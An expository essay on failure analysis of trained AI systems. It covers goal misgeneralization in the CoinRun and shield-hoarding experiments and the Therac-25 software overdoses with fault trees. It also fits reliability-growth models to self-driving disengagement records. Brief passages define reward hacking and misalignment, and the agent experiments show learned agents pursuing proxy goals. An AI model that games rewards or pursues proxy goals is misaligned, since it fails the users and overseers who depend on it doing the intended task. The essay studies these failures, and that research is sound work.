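# Failure analysis of learned AI systems that harm people without intending to

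## Faults, failures and unintended harm in trained systems

Engineers use failure analysis to work out why a system broke down or hurt someone. They developed its software methods for programs that people wrote line by line. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the smaller events that could combine to cause it, and a reliability-growth model estimates how failures become less frequent as programmers find and fix their mistakes. Many of the systems that now drive cars, rank patients or run commands on a computer contain parts that nobody wrote line by line, because their behaviour came from training on data or rewards. When such a system causes unintended harm, investigators usually point to something missing from the training, or to a difference between the conditions the system encountered and the data it had learned from. It is unclear whether these explanations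 serve the same purpose as the older ones.

### Fault, failure and hazard

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the wrong internal state that leads to a failure.

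A lift has a switch on each landing door that should stop the motor while the door is open. If the fourth-floor switch sticks in its closed position, the stuck switch is a fault. It can have no effect for months, because the door normally shuts anyway, and during that time it is called a dormant fault. If a parcel then holds the door open, the controller still registers a closed door and the lift leaves, which is a failure. The open shaft is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm, but nobody is harmed unless they walk through the doorway.

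Hazards and failures do not always occur together. A lift that will not move has failed but endangers nobody, and a hazard can arise while every part works as designed. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by judging failure against what the system is for rather than its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification in full and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. This matters a good deal for trained systems, which seldom have a complete specification. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines the unintentional failures of such systems in terms of outcomes that are "formally correct but completely unsafe".

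The word "adjudged" also means that someone has to decide which cause counts as the fault. In the lift, it could be the switch, the inspection schedule that missed it, or a design that relied on one switch. Two competent investigators could stop tracing the causes at different points.

### How a learned component comes about

A learned component is a part whose behaviour was set by training rather than written by hand. Its makers start with a general-purpose formula, nearly always a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. They then gather examples with the right answers attached, such as scans with diagnoses, or set up an environment in which the system acts and receives a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). They choose an objective, a score that training should raise or lower. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve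 the score, and repeats this often millions of times. Finally, the makers test the result on held-out data, examples that the optimiser never used. If the finished component chooses actions, it is called a learned policy.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the weak point of this procedure. Training searches for a setting $\theta$ of the weights whose function $f_\theta$ scores well on the training data. Two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ may both score well and still give different outputs on other inputs. Which one training finds depends on the inductive biases of the network design and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Held-out data will not distinguish them either if it comes from the same source as the training data.

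People wrote the training loop and the routine that multiplies inputs by weights. Reading every line of this code would show how the system computes an output, but not what it will do when a child steps off the kerb, because that depends on the weights. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for repair, because behaviour depends heavily on the training data, the settings and the optimiser, and people can hardly debug the weights. An inquiry therefore has no broken part, such as a stuck switch, to examine.

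### Three senses of "without intending to"

Harm can be unintended in at least three senses: the developer did not want it, the user did not ask for it, or the system was not aiming at it. An accident can be unintended in one sense but not in another.

Avižienis and colleagues divide non-malicious faults into mistakes, which the developer makes unknowingly, and bad decisions, which the developer makes on purpose, typically to save money or preserve performance, without realising what will follow. Developers often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after the system has failed. A developer who did not want the harm may therefore still have deliberately chosen what caused it.

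The closest match for the other two readings is the scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They define misuse as a user instructing the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, misalignment as the system causing harm knowing that the developer did not intend it, and a mistake as the system causing harm without knowing. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They use "knowing" very broadly, to include even a learned bias that works like an instinct, and they warn that real incidents will mix the categories.

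The third reading is therefore the hardest to apply. The 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues offers a more modest test, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can describe it as performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. An investigator can at least measure how well the system performs the task.

In the cases that follow, "accident" means that the first two readings hold. The term excludes misuse, as well as attacks, in which an adversary manipulates the system (Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds, from poisoned training data to stolen models). An investigation may have to find out whether the system was aiming at the harm.

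### Two explanations and one coin

One way to explain a failure is as a training shortfall, meaning that training lacked something or rewarded the wrong thing. There may have been too little data, wrong labels, incomplete tests, or an objective open to reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing the task. Another is as a distribution failure, meaning that the distribution of inputs in use differed from the one in training. A distribution is the range of possible inputs and how often each occurs. Siva Kumar and colleagues list "incomplete testing" and "distributional shifts" separately among unintended failures. A well-known experiment with a video game suggests that the two terms often describe the same failure.

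*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, until it reached the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles with skill, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward correctly specified the goal of getting the coin, but on the training levels an agent could earn the same reward by simply going right.

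To check what the agent had learned, researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy for the coin. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

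The failure is easy to miss in a summary statistic. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent collected the displaced coin in 59% of 50,000 levels, which sounds like partial success. But a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent was mostly bumping into coins on its way. (Their company's own method, which asked a person to choose between two candidate goals, reached 72%.)

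When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. It did so more often still when the share of these levels was larger.

Was the original failure a training shortfall or a distribution failure? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply a way to write down both at once. Call a level telling if pursuing the stand-in goal can cost reward there. Let $\alpha$ be the share of telling levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share in use, and scale the total reward for a level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the stand-in loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on a telling one, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Real training never finds the exact optimum. Suppose it stops somewhere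 within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. Then whenever

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

a policy that pursues the wrong goal is among the acceptable results. In use it can fall short of the best policy by more than $\beta C$, where $C$ is a floor under its loss on each telling level.

In the original CoinRun run, $\alpha$ was zero. "The training lacked levels with the coin elsewhere" describes $\alpha$, while "the test levels differed from the training levels" describes the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both statements convey the same facts, but they suggest different remedies. A developer can raise $\alpha$ by training on more varied levels, and an operator can keep $\beta$ low by not using the system in places where the coin might have moved. The choice of wording in an inquiry can therefore determine who is considered responsible for preventing the accident, even when everyone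 agrees on what happened.

The inequality shows only that a bad result is possible. Experiments have to establish how much variety is enough, and the 2% figure does not generalize well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun experimenters did not try shares between zero and 2%. In their own maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one in two cases, and about 1% in the third. Agents can also learn the wrong behavior when the information they need is present in training. In one game built by Shah and colleagues, agents earned reward for apples and never for shields, but monsters were nearly always present during the short training episodes, so hoarding shields indirectly helped the agents earn reward. In longer episodes, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples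 as a result. Training on longer episodes fixed the problem.

CoinRun, an older experiment with a small network and an arcade game, remains the stock example of a trained agent pursuing the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells it and notes that developers cannot fully predict what behaviours training will produce. Later work has added theory, remedies and some prediction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that keep selecting the levels on which the current policy falls furthest below the best achievable score. Rare levels that distinguish the two goals then come up more often, and in one maze game a 1% share of such levels was enough to prevent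 the failure. The approach worked badly where the method misjudged the best achievable score, and it cannot select a kind of level that never turns up.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another, and recorded which object each agent chose in 276 new pairings. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second target. A simple model of the training history predicted the choices fairly well, and a version that used only the last stage did worse. These were small agents in one type of maze, each trained once. If the result carries over to larger systems, an investigator who examines only the final round of training may miss causes from earlier training.

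### Why a fixed program seems to fail at random

Many programs give the same output every time they receive the same input in the same internal state. Engineers still speak of their failure rates because the events that trigger failures happen by chance outside the program. In the lift, the parcel's arrival was random, although nothing about the stuck switch was.

The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which the different kinds of input occur in real use. Write $P(x)$ for the probability of input $x$, and $F$ for the set of inputs on which the program fails. The probability of failure on any one use is then

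$$p = \sum_{x \in F} P(x).$$

If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, a program has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 uses without failing, and a tester who saw that record could easily think the program sound. Large programs are even harder to test because, as Avižienis and colleagues observe, most of their remaining faults depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that are very hard to reproduce. Language models usually add randomness by drawing each piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a wrong answer once and a right one the next time.

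A failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile. The rerun CoinRun agent missed about 41% of the scattered coins, but the same weights would have given a quite different figure with every coin back at the end of the level. This is why Avižienis and colleagues want the inputs used in reliability testing to represent the operational profile. An engineer can sometimes identify part of $F$ by reading hand-written code. Testers of a learned component mostly have to sample inputs instead, so their estimate is only as good as their guess about which inputs the component will receive in use.

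## The Therac-25 overdoses and fault-tree analysis

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. People had written all of its software by hand, so an investigator could read the instructions that led to an accident. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account and draws on lawsuits, regulators' files and the manufacturer's letters. Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*, a later version of the account, that no official investigation took place. The causes of some of the overdoses remain uncertain.

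### The machine and its accidents

A medical linear accelerator fires a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. The electrons treat shallow tissue directly, and for deeper tissue the machine converts them into X-rays. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could deliver both treatments. A turntable with three positions moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. In the electron position, magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, a target turned the electrons into X-rays and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. In the third position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

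The main hazard was therefore a beam at X-ray strength with the target and filter out of its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block the beam unless the equipment is in place) to guard against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The dose estimates below are rough because clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results on different machines.

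| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November | Disputed, probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, later skin grafts | Unknown |
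| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; death after five months | Editing fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in a later test | Brain injury; death after three weeks | Editing fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death in April, with terminal cancer already present | Counter fault |

### Building a fault tree

AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree in March 1983, more than two years before the first accident. H. A. Watson invented the technique at Bell Laboratories in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, according to Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis*. The standard text is still Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues' *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which grew out of work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

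An analyst begins with one specific unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins the causes to the event above if any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them if all must happen together. The analyst then breaks down each cause the same way, stopping at basic events, such as a broken resistor, that need no further explanation or have a known probability.

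Take a building with a smoke detector, a heat detector and a siren that either detector can set off. The top event $T$ is that a fire breaks out and no alarm sounds. This happens if the siren fails ($A$), or if the smoke detector misses the fire ($S$) and the heat detector misses it too ($H$):

$$T = A \lor (S \land H).$$

A cut set is any group of basic events that together produce the top event. Siren failure and the smoke detector missing the fire form a cut set, but the siren failure is enough by itself. Removing unnecessary events leaves the minimal cut sets, which here are $\{A\}$ and $\{S, H\}$. A minimal cut set with only one member deserves attention first because that event alone can cause the accident.

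To get a probability, the analyst multiplies at an AND gate, provided the inputs are independent. At an OR gate one minus the product of the chances that each input does not occur gives the answer. Suppose each detector misses a fire with probability 0.001 and the siren fails with probability 0.00001. Both detectors miss with probability

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001,$$

and the top event has probability

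$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)(1 - 0.000001) \approx 0.000011.$$

Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives nearly the same figure, but this shortcut works only for rare events. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65. In the alarm, most of the remaining risk comes from the siren, so a third detector would reduce the risk only slightly.

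The multiplication for the two detectors is the step most likely to be wrong. Suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from something that disables both, such as a failed power supply that they share. Call this common cause $C$, with probability 0.0001, and let $s$ and $h$ be the misses that affect only one detector, with probability 0.0009 each. Now $S$ becomes $C \lor s$ and $H$ becomes $C \lor h$, and

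$$(C \lor s) \land (C \lor h) = C \lor (s \land h).$$

The common cause is now a minimal cut set of its own. Both detectors miss with probability

$$0.0001 + (1 - 0.0001) \times 0.0009^2 \approx 0.0001,$$

about 100 times the earlier figure, although each detector is exactly as reliable as before. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that no automatic method can find common causes from the tree alone, because they depend on things outside it. Somebody who knows the system has to think of them.

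Engineers often combine a fault tree with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each component could fail and what would follow. Because this analysis works forward from one component at a time to the harm, it is good at finding single failures but can miss dangerous combinations.

### Software in the tree of 1983

AECL's fault tree included the computer but apparently not its program. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They also assumed that software does not wear out, and that the computer would fail only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. The tree nevertheless had boxes for "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of $10^{-11}$, and "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, but the report did not justify either number.

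Given those assumptions, the figures could at best describe how rarely the electronics would corrupt a correct program. They left out failures caused by errors in the program itself. The tree included an event close to the mismatch between selected mode and beam settings that later killed two people in Tyler, but the analysts had excluded the programming errors that caused it.

Testing could not have produced such numbers either. If each treatment has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ treatments without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. Showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is no higher than $10^{-11}$ would therefore take about 300 billion treatments without a failure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. A month before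 the first Tyler accident, Leveson (1986) wrote in *Building Safe Software* that software engineering could not guarantee the extreme reliability that safety-critical systems need, and perhaps could not even measure it.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes the new analysis AECL carried out after the accidents. This time the company based its software failure rate on the program's history, but it gave every software event the same rate, $10^{-4}$ per hour. The sidebar compares this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. Many of the new trees contained a computer malfunction, so their totals depended on the rate AECL had picked. The sidebar still describes the trees as useful for finding paths to an accident and comparing their importance. I think drawing the trees was more useful than calculating their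 probabilities.

### The editing fault at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready" and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units, though she had requested 202. It treated the interruption as a pause, so she could resume with one key, as she often did. The patient, already hurt, was getting up from the table when the operator pressed it. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

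AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction in a day of tests, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into use. Four days later, on 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient.

This time the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually got Malfunction 54 to appear and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager told him that the edits had to be fast.

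The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. From AECL's description to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Leveson and Turner reconstructed roughly this sequence:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode in a variable of two bytes and marks data entry as complete.
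2. The data-entry routine uses one byte of this variable to look up the beam settings for X-rays. It then starts setting the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine runs several times while the magnets move. It looks for edits only if a certain flag is on, but it switches that flag off at the end of its first run.
4. The operator changes the mode to electrons and returns to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds are up. A separate task reads the other byte and turns the turntable to the electron position.
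5. The magnets finish moving. The data-entry routine finds data entry marked as complete and hands over to the next phase without looking up the beam settings again.

The beam was still set for X-rays, while the turntable was positioned for electrons and the screen showed electron mode. The software seems not to have checked for such a mismatch. The operator could not tell from the display that the dose was too high, because the intense beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation and they registered a low dose.

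AECL repaired the code in two places. It moved the instruction that switches off the flag to the end of the magnet routine, so the delay routine now checks for edits on every run. It also added a variable that records whether the cursor has left the bottom line, and data entry stays open until the cursor returns. An engineer can trace the old sequence through the new code and see that the flag is now on when the edit in step 4 occurs, so the magnet routine exits and the data-entry routine looks up the settings again. The same reasoning applies to every edit made during the eight seconds, including untested ones.

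An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data appeared to prove that the repair did not work. It turned out that a technician had filled in the test form incorrectly.

The probability of failure also depended on the machine's operational profile, or how it was used. The Tyler machine had been used on more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. Typing speed grows with practice, so the probability of failure could rise with no change to the program. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger found the same fault in the Therac-20. It had blown fuses up to three times a week when new students were learning on the machine, and then not at all for months. Students made more varied mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways.

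### The counter at Yakima

The second accident at Yakima, on 17 January 1987, had a different cause. The patient was due to receive 86 rads, including two small exposures to check the position. The operator went into the room and rotated the turntable to the mirror position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, either in the room or at the console. This should have moved the turntable into place for X-rays, but the beam came on while the mirror was still in its path.

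A routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times while the machine got ready, adding one to a variable named Class3 on every pass. Another task checked the position of the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold values only from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave zero. The task therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass, and the operator gave the command during one of those passes.

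Any non-zero value of Class3 meant "check the turntable". AECL fixed the bug by setting Class3 to the same non-zero value on each pass instead of incrementing it, so the variable can never roll over to zero and the check always runs.

Investigators could not reproduce this failure as Hager had reproduced the one in Tyler, and their tests found nothing wrong with the machine. The hospital physicist reproduced its effect by firing the beam at a film with the turntable deliberately left in the mirror position. The result appeared to match a film that the operator had accidentally left under the patient. AECL spent a week on the hardware before it turned to the program and found the counter. The explanation therefore rests on the code and the films. It is still a good one, because anyone can work out that a one-byte counter returns to zero after 255.

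### A wrong diagnosis and missing interlocks

AECL could read the Therac-25's code, but this did not help while it was looking for the fault in the hardware. After the July 1985 overdose in Hamilton, the company could not reproduce the malfunction and suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position. It simulated the switch errors it had in mind and found real weaknesses in the design. It then changed the switch system so that one failed switch could no longer give a false position, and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". In its final report on the accident, AECL admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

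When a patient in Yakima developed a strange striped burn that December, the staff considered the trays that shaped the beam, a reaction to chemotherapy, and the wires in her heating pad, which they X-rayed. Their physicist later wrote that, given the size of the reported improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault. AECL also assured them in writing that the machine could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

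Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL obtained its figure by multiplying the failure probability of a switch by those of other safeguards. Even if that product was right, it covered only some of the cut sets. In the fire alarm example, making a double miss 100,000 times less likely lowers the total risk only from 0.000011 to about 0.00001, because the siren can still fail. An FDA official concluded in 1987 that the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident. If so, the new switches did not fix the cause of the Hamilton accident.

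In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation authority asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January 1986. AECL did not install it until after the second Yakima accident. On the Therac-20, protective circuits responded to the Tyler fault by blowing a fuse, which prevented an overdose. The minimal cut set for an overdose through that fault therefore contained both the software error and a failure of the protective circuits on the Therac-20, but only the software error on the Therac-25.

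The final corrections included a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did. The FDA's Ed Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the dangerous software problems had been found, but was confident that the added safeguards would prevent catastrophic results. That conclusion seems right, because two successful repairs each removed one failure without revealing how many others remained.

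Three decades after the overdoses, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. When it does, a software error could become a common cause of failure in both the backup and the system it protects.

Investigators never identified the fault behind the Marietta accident or the first Yakima accident. The Therac-25 kept no record of the software's internal state, and in Marietta even the printout of treatment data was switched off. Leveson and Turner note that without such a record, nobody can tell whether a sensor sent a wrong reading, the software sent a wrong command, or a moving part briefly failed. Even with access to the program, investigators would still need a record of what it did that day.

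### Tracing a hazard back through the code

A fault tree can extend into a program's code instead of treating the software as a single box. In software fault-tree analysis, the analyst assumes that the program has produced a dangerous output and works backwards through its statements, determining what must have been true just before each one ran. If every path ends in a contradiction, the program's logic cannot produce that output. If a path leads back to possible inputs, the analyst has found a way for the accident to happen.

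A handbook page by NASA illustrates this with a short program, in which all the variables are whole numbers and the hazard is an output of $Z$ greater than 100:

```
while B > X do
    B := B - 1
    Z := Z + 10
end
if Z >= 100 then output Z
```

Working upwards, the output statement is dangerous if $Z$ exceeds 100 when the loop ends. The loop runs $B - X$ times if $B$ starts out greater than $X$, and adds 10 each time. The danger therefore exists if, at the start,

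$$B > X \quad \text{and} \quad Z + 10(B - X) > 100.$$

If $B$ is not greater than $X$, the loop never runs, and $Z$ must have been above 100 already. If $B = 8$, $X = 2$ and $Z = 50$, the loop runs and the program outputs 110. A programmer can now add a test before the loop that catches exactly these starting values.

The same reasoning works on the Yakima fault. If the beam comes on with the turntable in the mirror position, the program must have found no malfunction recorded, although the turntable was out of place. So the position check had not run, which means Class3 was zero, as it is on every 256th pass. In the repaired program Class3 is never zero, so this branch ends in a contradiction. Nobody at AECL appears to have drawn such a branch in 1983.

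Leveson's 1986 paper explains why fault-tree analysis can take less work than proving a whole program correct. A proof of correctness needs a complete description of what the program should do, while a safety analysis needs only the states it must never reach. Analysts can also abandon a path at the first contradiction. NASA reports that an analysis of about 6,000 lines of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear plant took three months of one person's work, compared with 30 years for full verification. It found no errors, but led the engineers to add run-time checks. On the FIREWHEEL spacecraft, analysts examined about 1,200 lines of extensively tested code and found that an unexpected condition in the environment could have caused the loss of the spacecraft. NASA doubts that the analysis would take so little work for much larger programs.

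Fault-tree analysis requires someone to name the hazard beforehand. A hazard described only as "system fails" is too vague to trace, and NASA warns that analysts may miss hazards in a complex system or disagree about where to stop. Cha (1991), in *A Safety-Critical Software Design and Verification Technique*, therefore starts the backward analysis from the software's safety requirements and uses it to find the modules that affect safety. However, Leveson and Turner attribute most computer-related accidents to requirements that omitted or mishandled some condition, and they regard the Therac-25 as unusual because its accidents involved coding errors.

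NASA's page describes air traffic software that had proved very reliable in the United States. When controllers tried to use it in Britain, the map folded in half at the Greenwich meridian because the program did not provide for both east and west longitudes. As when the CoinRun coin moved, the inputs had changed and an old assumption no longer held, but here a programmer could find the assumption in the code.

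The analyst also needs a program that is simple enough to follow and whose statements have exact meanings. Even then, the proof covers only the program as written. *Software fault trees and weakest preconditions* objects that the standard templates for translating statements into trees cover only logical errors and leave out errors in the compiler or memory.

The Therac-25's software was hard to read. Its tasks shared variables with almost no coordination, and its documentation was thin. When AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the code after the accidents, he found no path to a wrong result in the routines for beam shut-off and dose calibration. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could be sure of this in such a program. He found none in the routines for scanning and energy selection either, but that code was so complex, and used so many variables, that he could not vouch for it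 with much confidence in the time available. AECL fitted both scanning and energy selection with interlocks that worked without the computer.

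## Self-driving test fleets and reliability-growth models

After the repairs to the Therac-25, nobody knew how many faults its software still contained. Reliability-growth models can be used to estimate this from the timing of failures during testing. If failures come further apart as programmers fix the faults they find, the trend gives some idea of how often the program will fail next month. Statisticians have tried these models on self-driving cars, whose software includes learned components. They used reports that California required from companies and made public, which showed how often test cars left automated mode.

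### A shrinking stock of faults

The basic argument assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, each causing failures at some rate. It also assumes that programmers find and remove the fault behind each failure without adding another, and that the operational profile stays the same. Failures must then become rarer, because each repair leaves fewer faults to cause them.

The Jelinski-Moranda model is the most literal version. It starts with $N$ faults that all have the same failure rate $\phi$. Before the $i$-th failure, programmers have made $i-1$ repairs, so the program fails at the rate

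$$\lambda_i = \phi\,(N - i + 1).$$

Each repair lowers the rate by $\phi$, and after $N$ repairs the program is perfect.

The Goel-Okumoto model treats the number of faults as random, with an expected value of $a$. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, give its formula for the expected number of faults found by time $t$:

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}).$$

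Here $b$ is the rate at which testing detects each fault. The slope of this curve is the failure intensity, or expected number of failures per hour:

$$\lambda(t) = ab\,e^{-bt} = b\,[a - m(t)].$$

Suppose a program has 50 expected faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per hour. After 100 hours, testers should have found $50(1 - e^{-2})$, or about 43. The remaining seven or so cause about 0.135 failures per hour, or roughly one every seven hours. The program has a 29% chance of running for the next ten hours without a failure. A manager who wants no more than one failure per 1,000 hours can solve for $t$ and plan about 345 hours of testing in total.

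The Musa-Okumoto model does without the finite stock. In the form used by Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, the failure intensity falls by the same percentage with every expected failure. If $\lambda_0$ is the starting intensity, $\theta$ sets the speed of the decline and $\mu$ is the expected number of failures by time $\tau$, then

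$$\lambda(\mu) = \lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}, \qquad \mu(\tau) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta\tau).$$

This makes sense if testers tend to run into the most troublesome faults first, so that later repairs achieve less.

The two models can fit the same test record and still give very different forecasts. If the Musa-Okumoto model has the same starting intensity of one failure per hour and the same 43 failures in 100 hours, $\theta$ must be about 0.035. At 50 hours the two curves differ by fewer than three failures, a gap that chance could easily hide. But the Musa-Okumoto model takes about 29,000 hours to reach one failure per 1,000 hours, compared with 345 for Goel-Okumoto. More data would help distinguish them, but Kim and colleagues point out that failures are scarce early in testing and in safety-critical systems, and that growth models are less accurate in both cases.

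### The California records

A disengagement happens when a test car's system asks the human driver to take over, or when the driver takes over unasked because the car seems to be driving unsafely. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reports that 144 cars drove 1,116,605 automated miles in California between 2014 and 2017, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. There were more than 100 disengagements for every accident, which helps explain why statisticians preferred to model disengagements.

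Merkel used the records of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, and Cruise, then part of General Motors. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles in California and Cruise about 141,000. The public records gave monthly mileage but not the distance driven at each disengagement, so Merkel fitted curves to the cumulative monthly totals. The Musa-Okumoto curve typically missed the recorded total by about 2.5 disengagements for each company. The Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve in which failures first become more frequent and then rarer, missed by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise.

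To test the models' predictions, Merkel refitted them to the first two-thirds of the months. The fitting routine found no plausible Gompertz curve. The Musa-Okumoto curve did reasonably well, with typical errors of 2.9 for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise, although it forecast too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. This result is encouraging but a little less impressive than it looks, because each month's cumulative total includes all the earlier ones, and a smooth curve will tend to stay close to such a total.

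In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months and checked each model's past forecasts before trusting its next one. They didn't have the exact distances between disengagements, so they placed each month's events at random points in that month's mileage and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results.

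After each disengagement, each model forecast the distance to the next one as a probability distribution. If a model is well calibrated, the true distance falls below its median forecast about half the time, below its 10% point about a tenth of the time, and so on. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. The researchers then used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts, which removed much of the bias and brought the models' forecasts closer together. Their best estimate of the median distance to Waymo's next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

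From December 2017 the companies reported the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used two years of these reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Of the three standard models, Gompertz fitted best for Waymo and Cruise, Musa-Okumoto for Zoox, and Weibull for Pony AI. But for Waymo the fit scores of Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto were almost identical (2769.70 and 2769.78, where lower is better). A flexible curve with no fixed shape scored better than all three standard models for every company except Zoox. The study compared how well the models fitted the data used to estimate them, and did not test forecasts.

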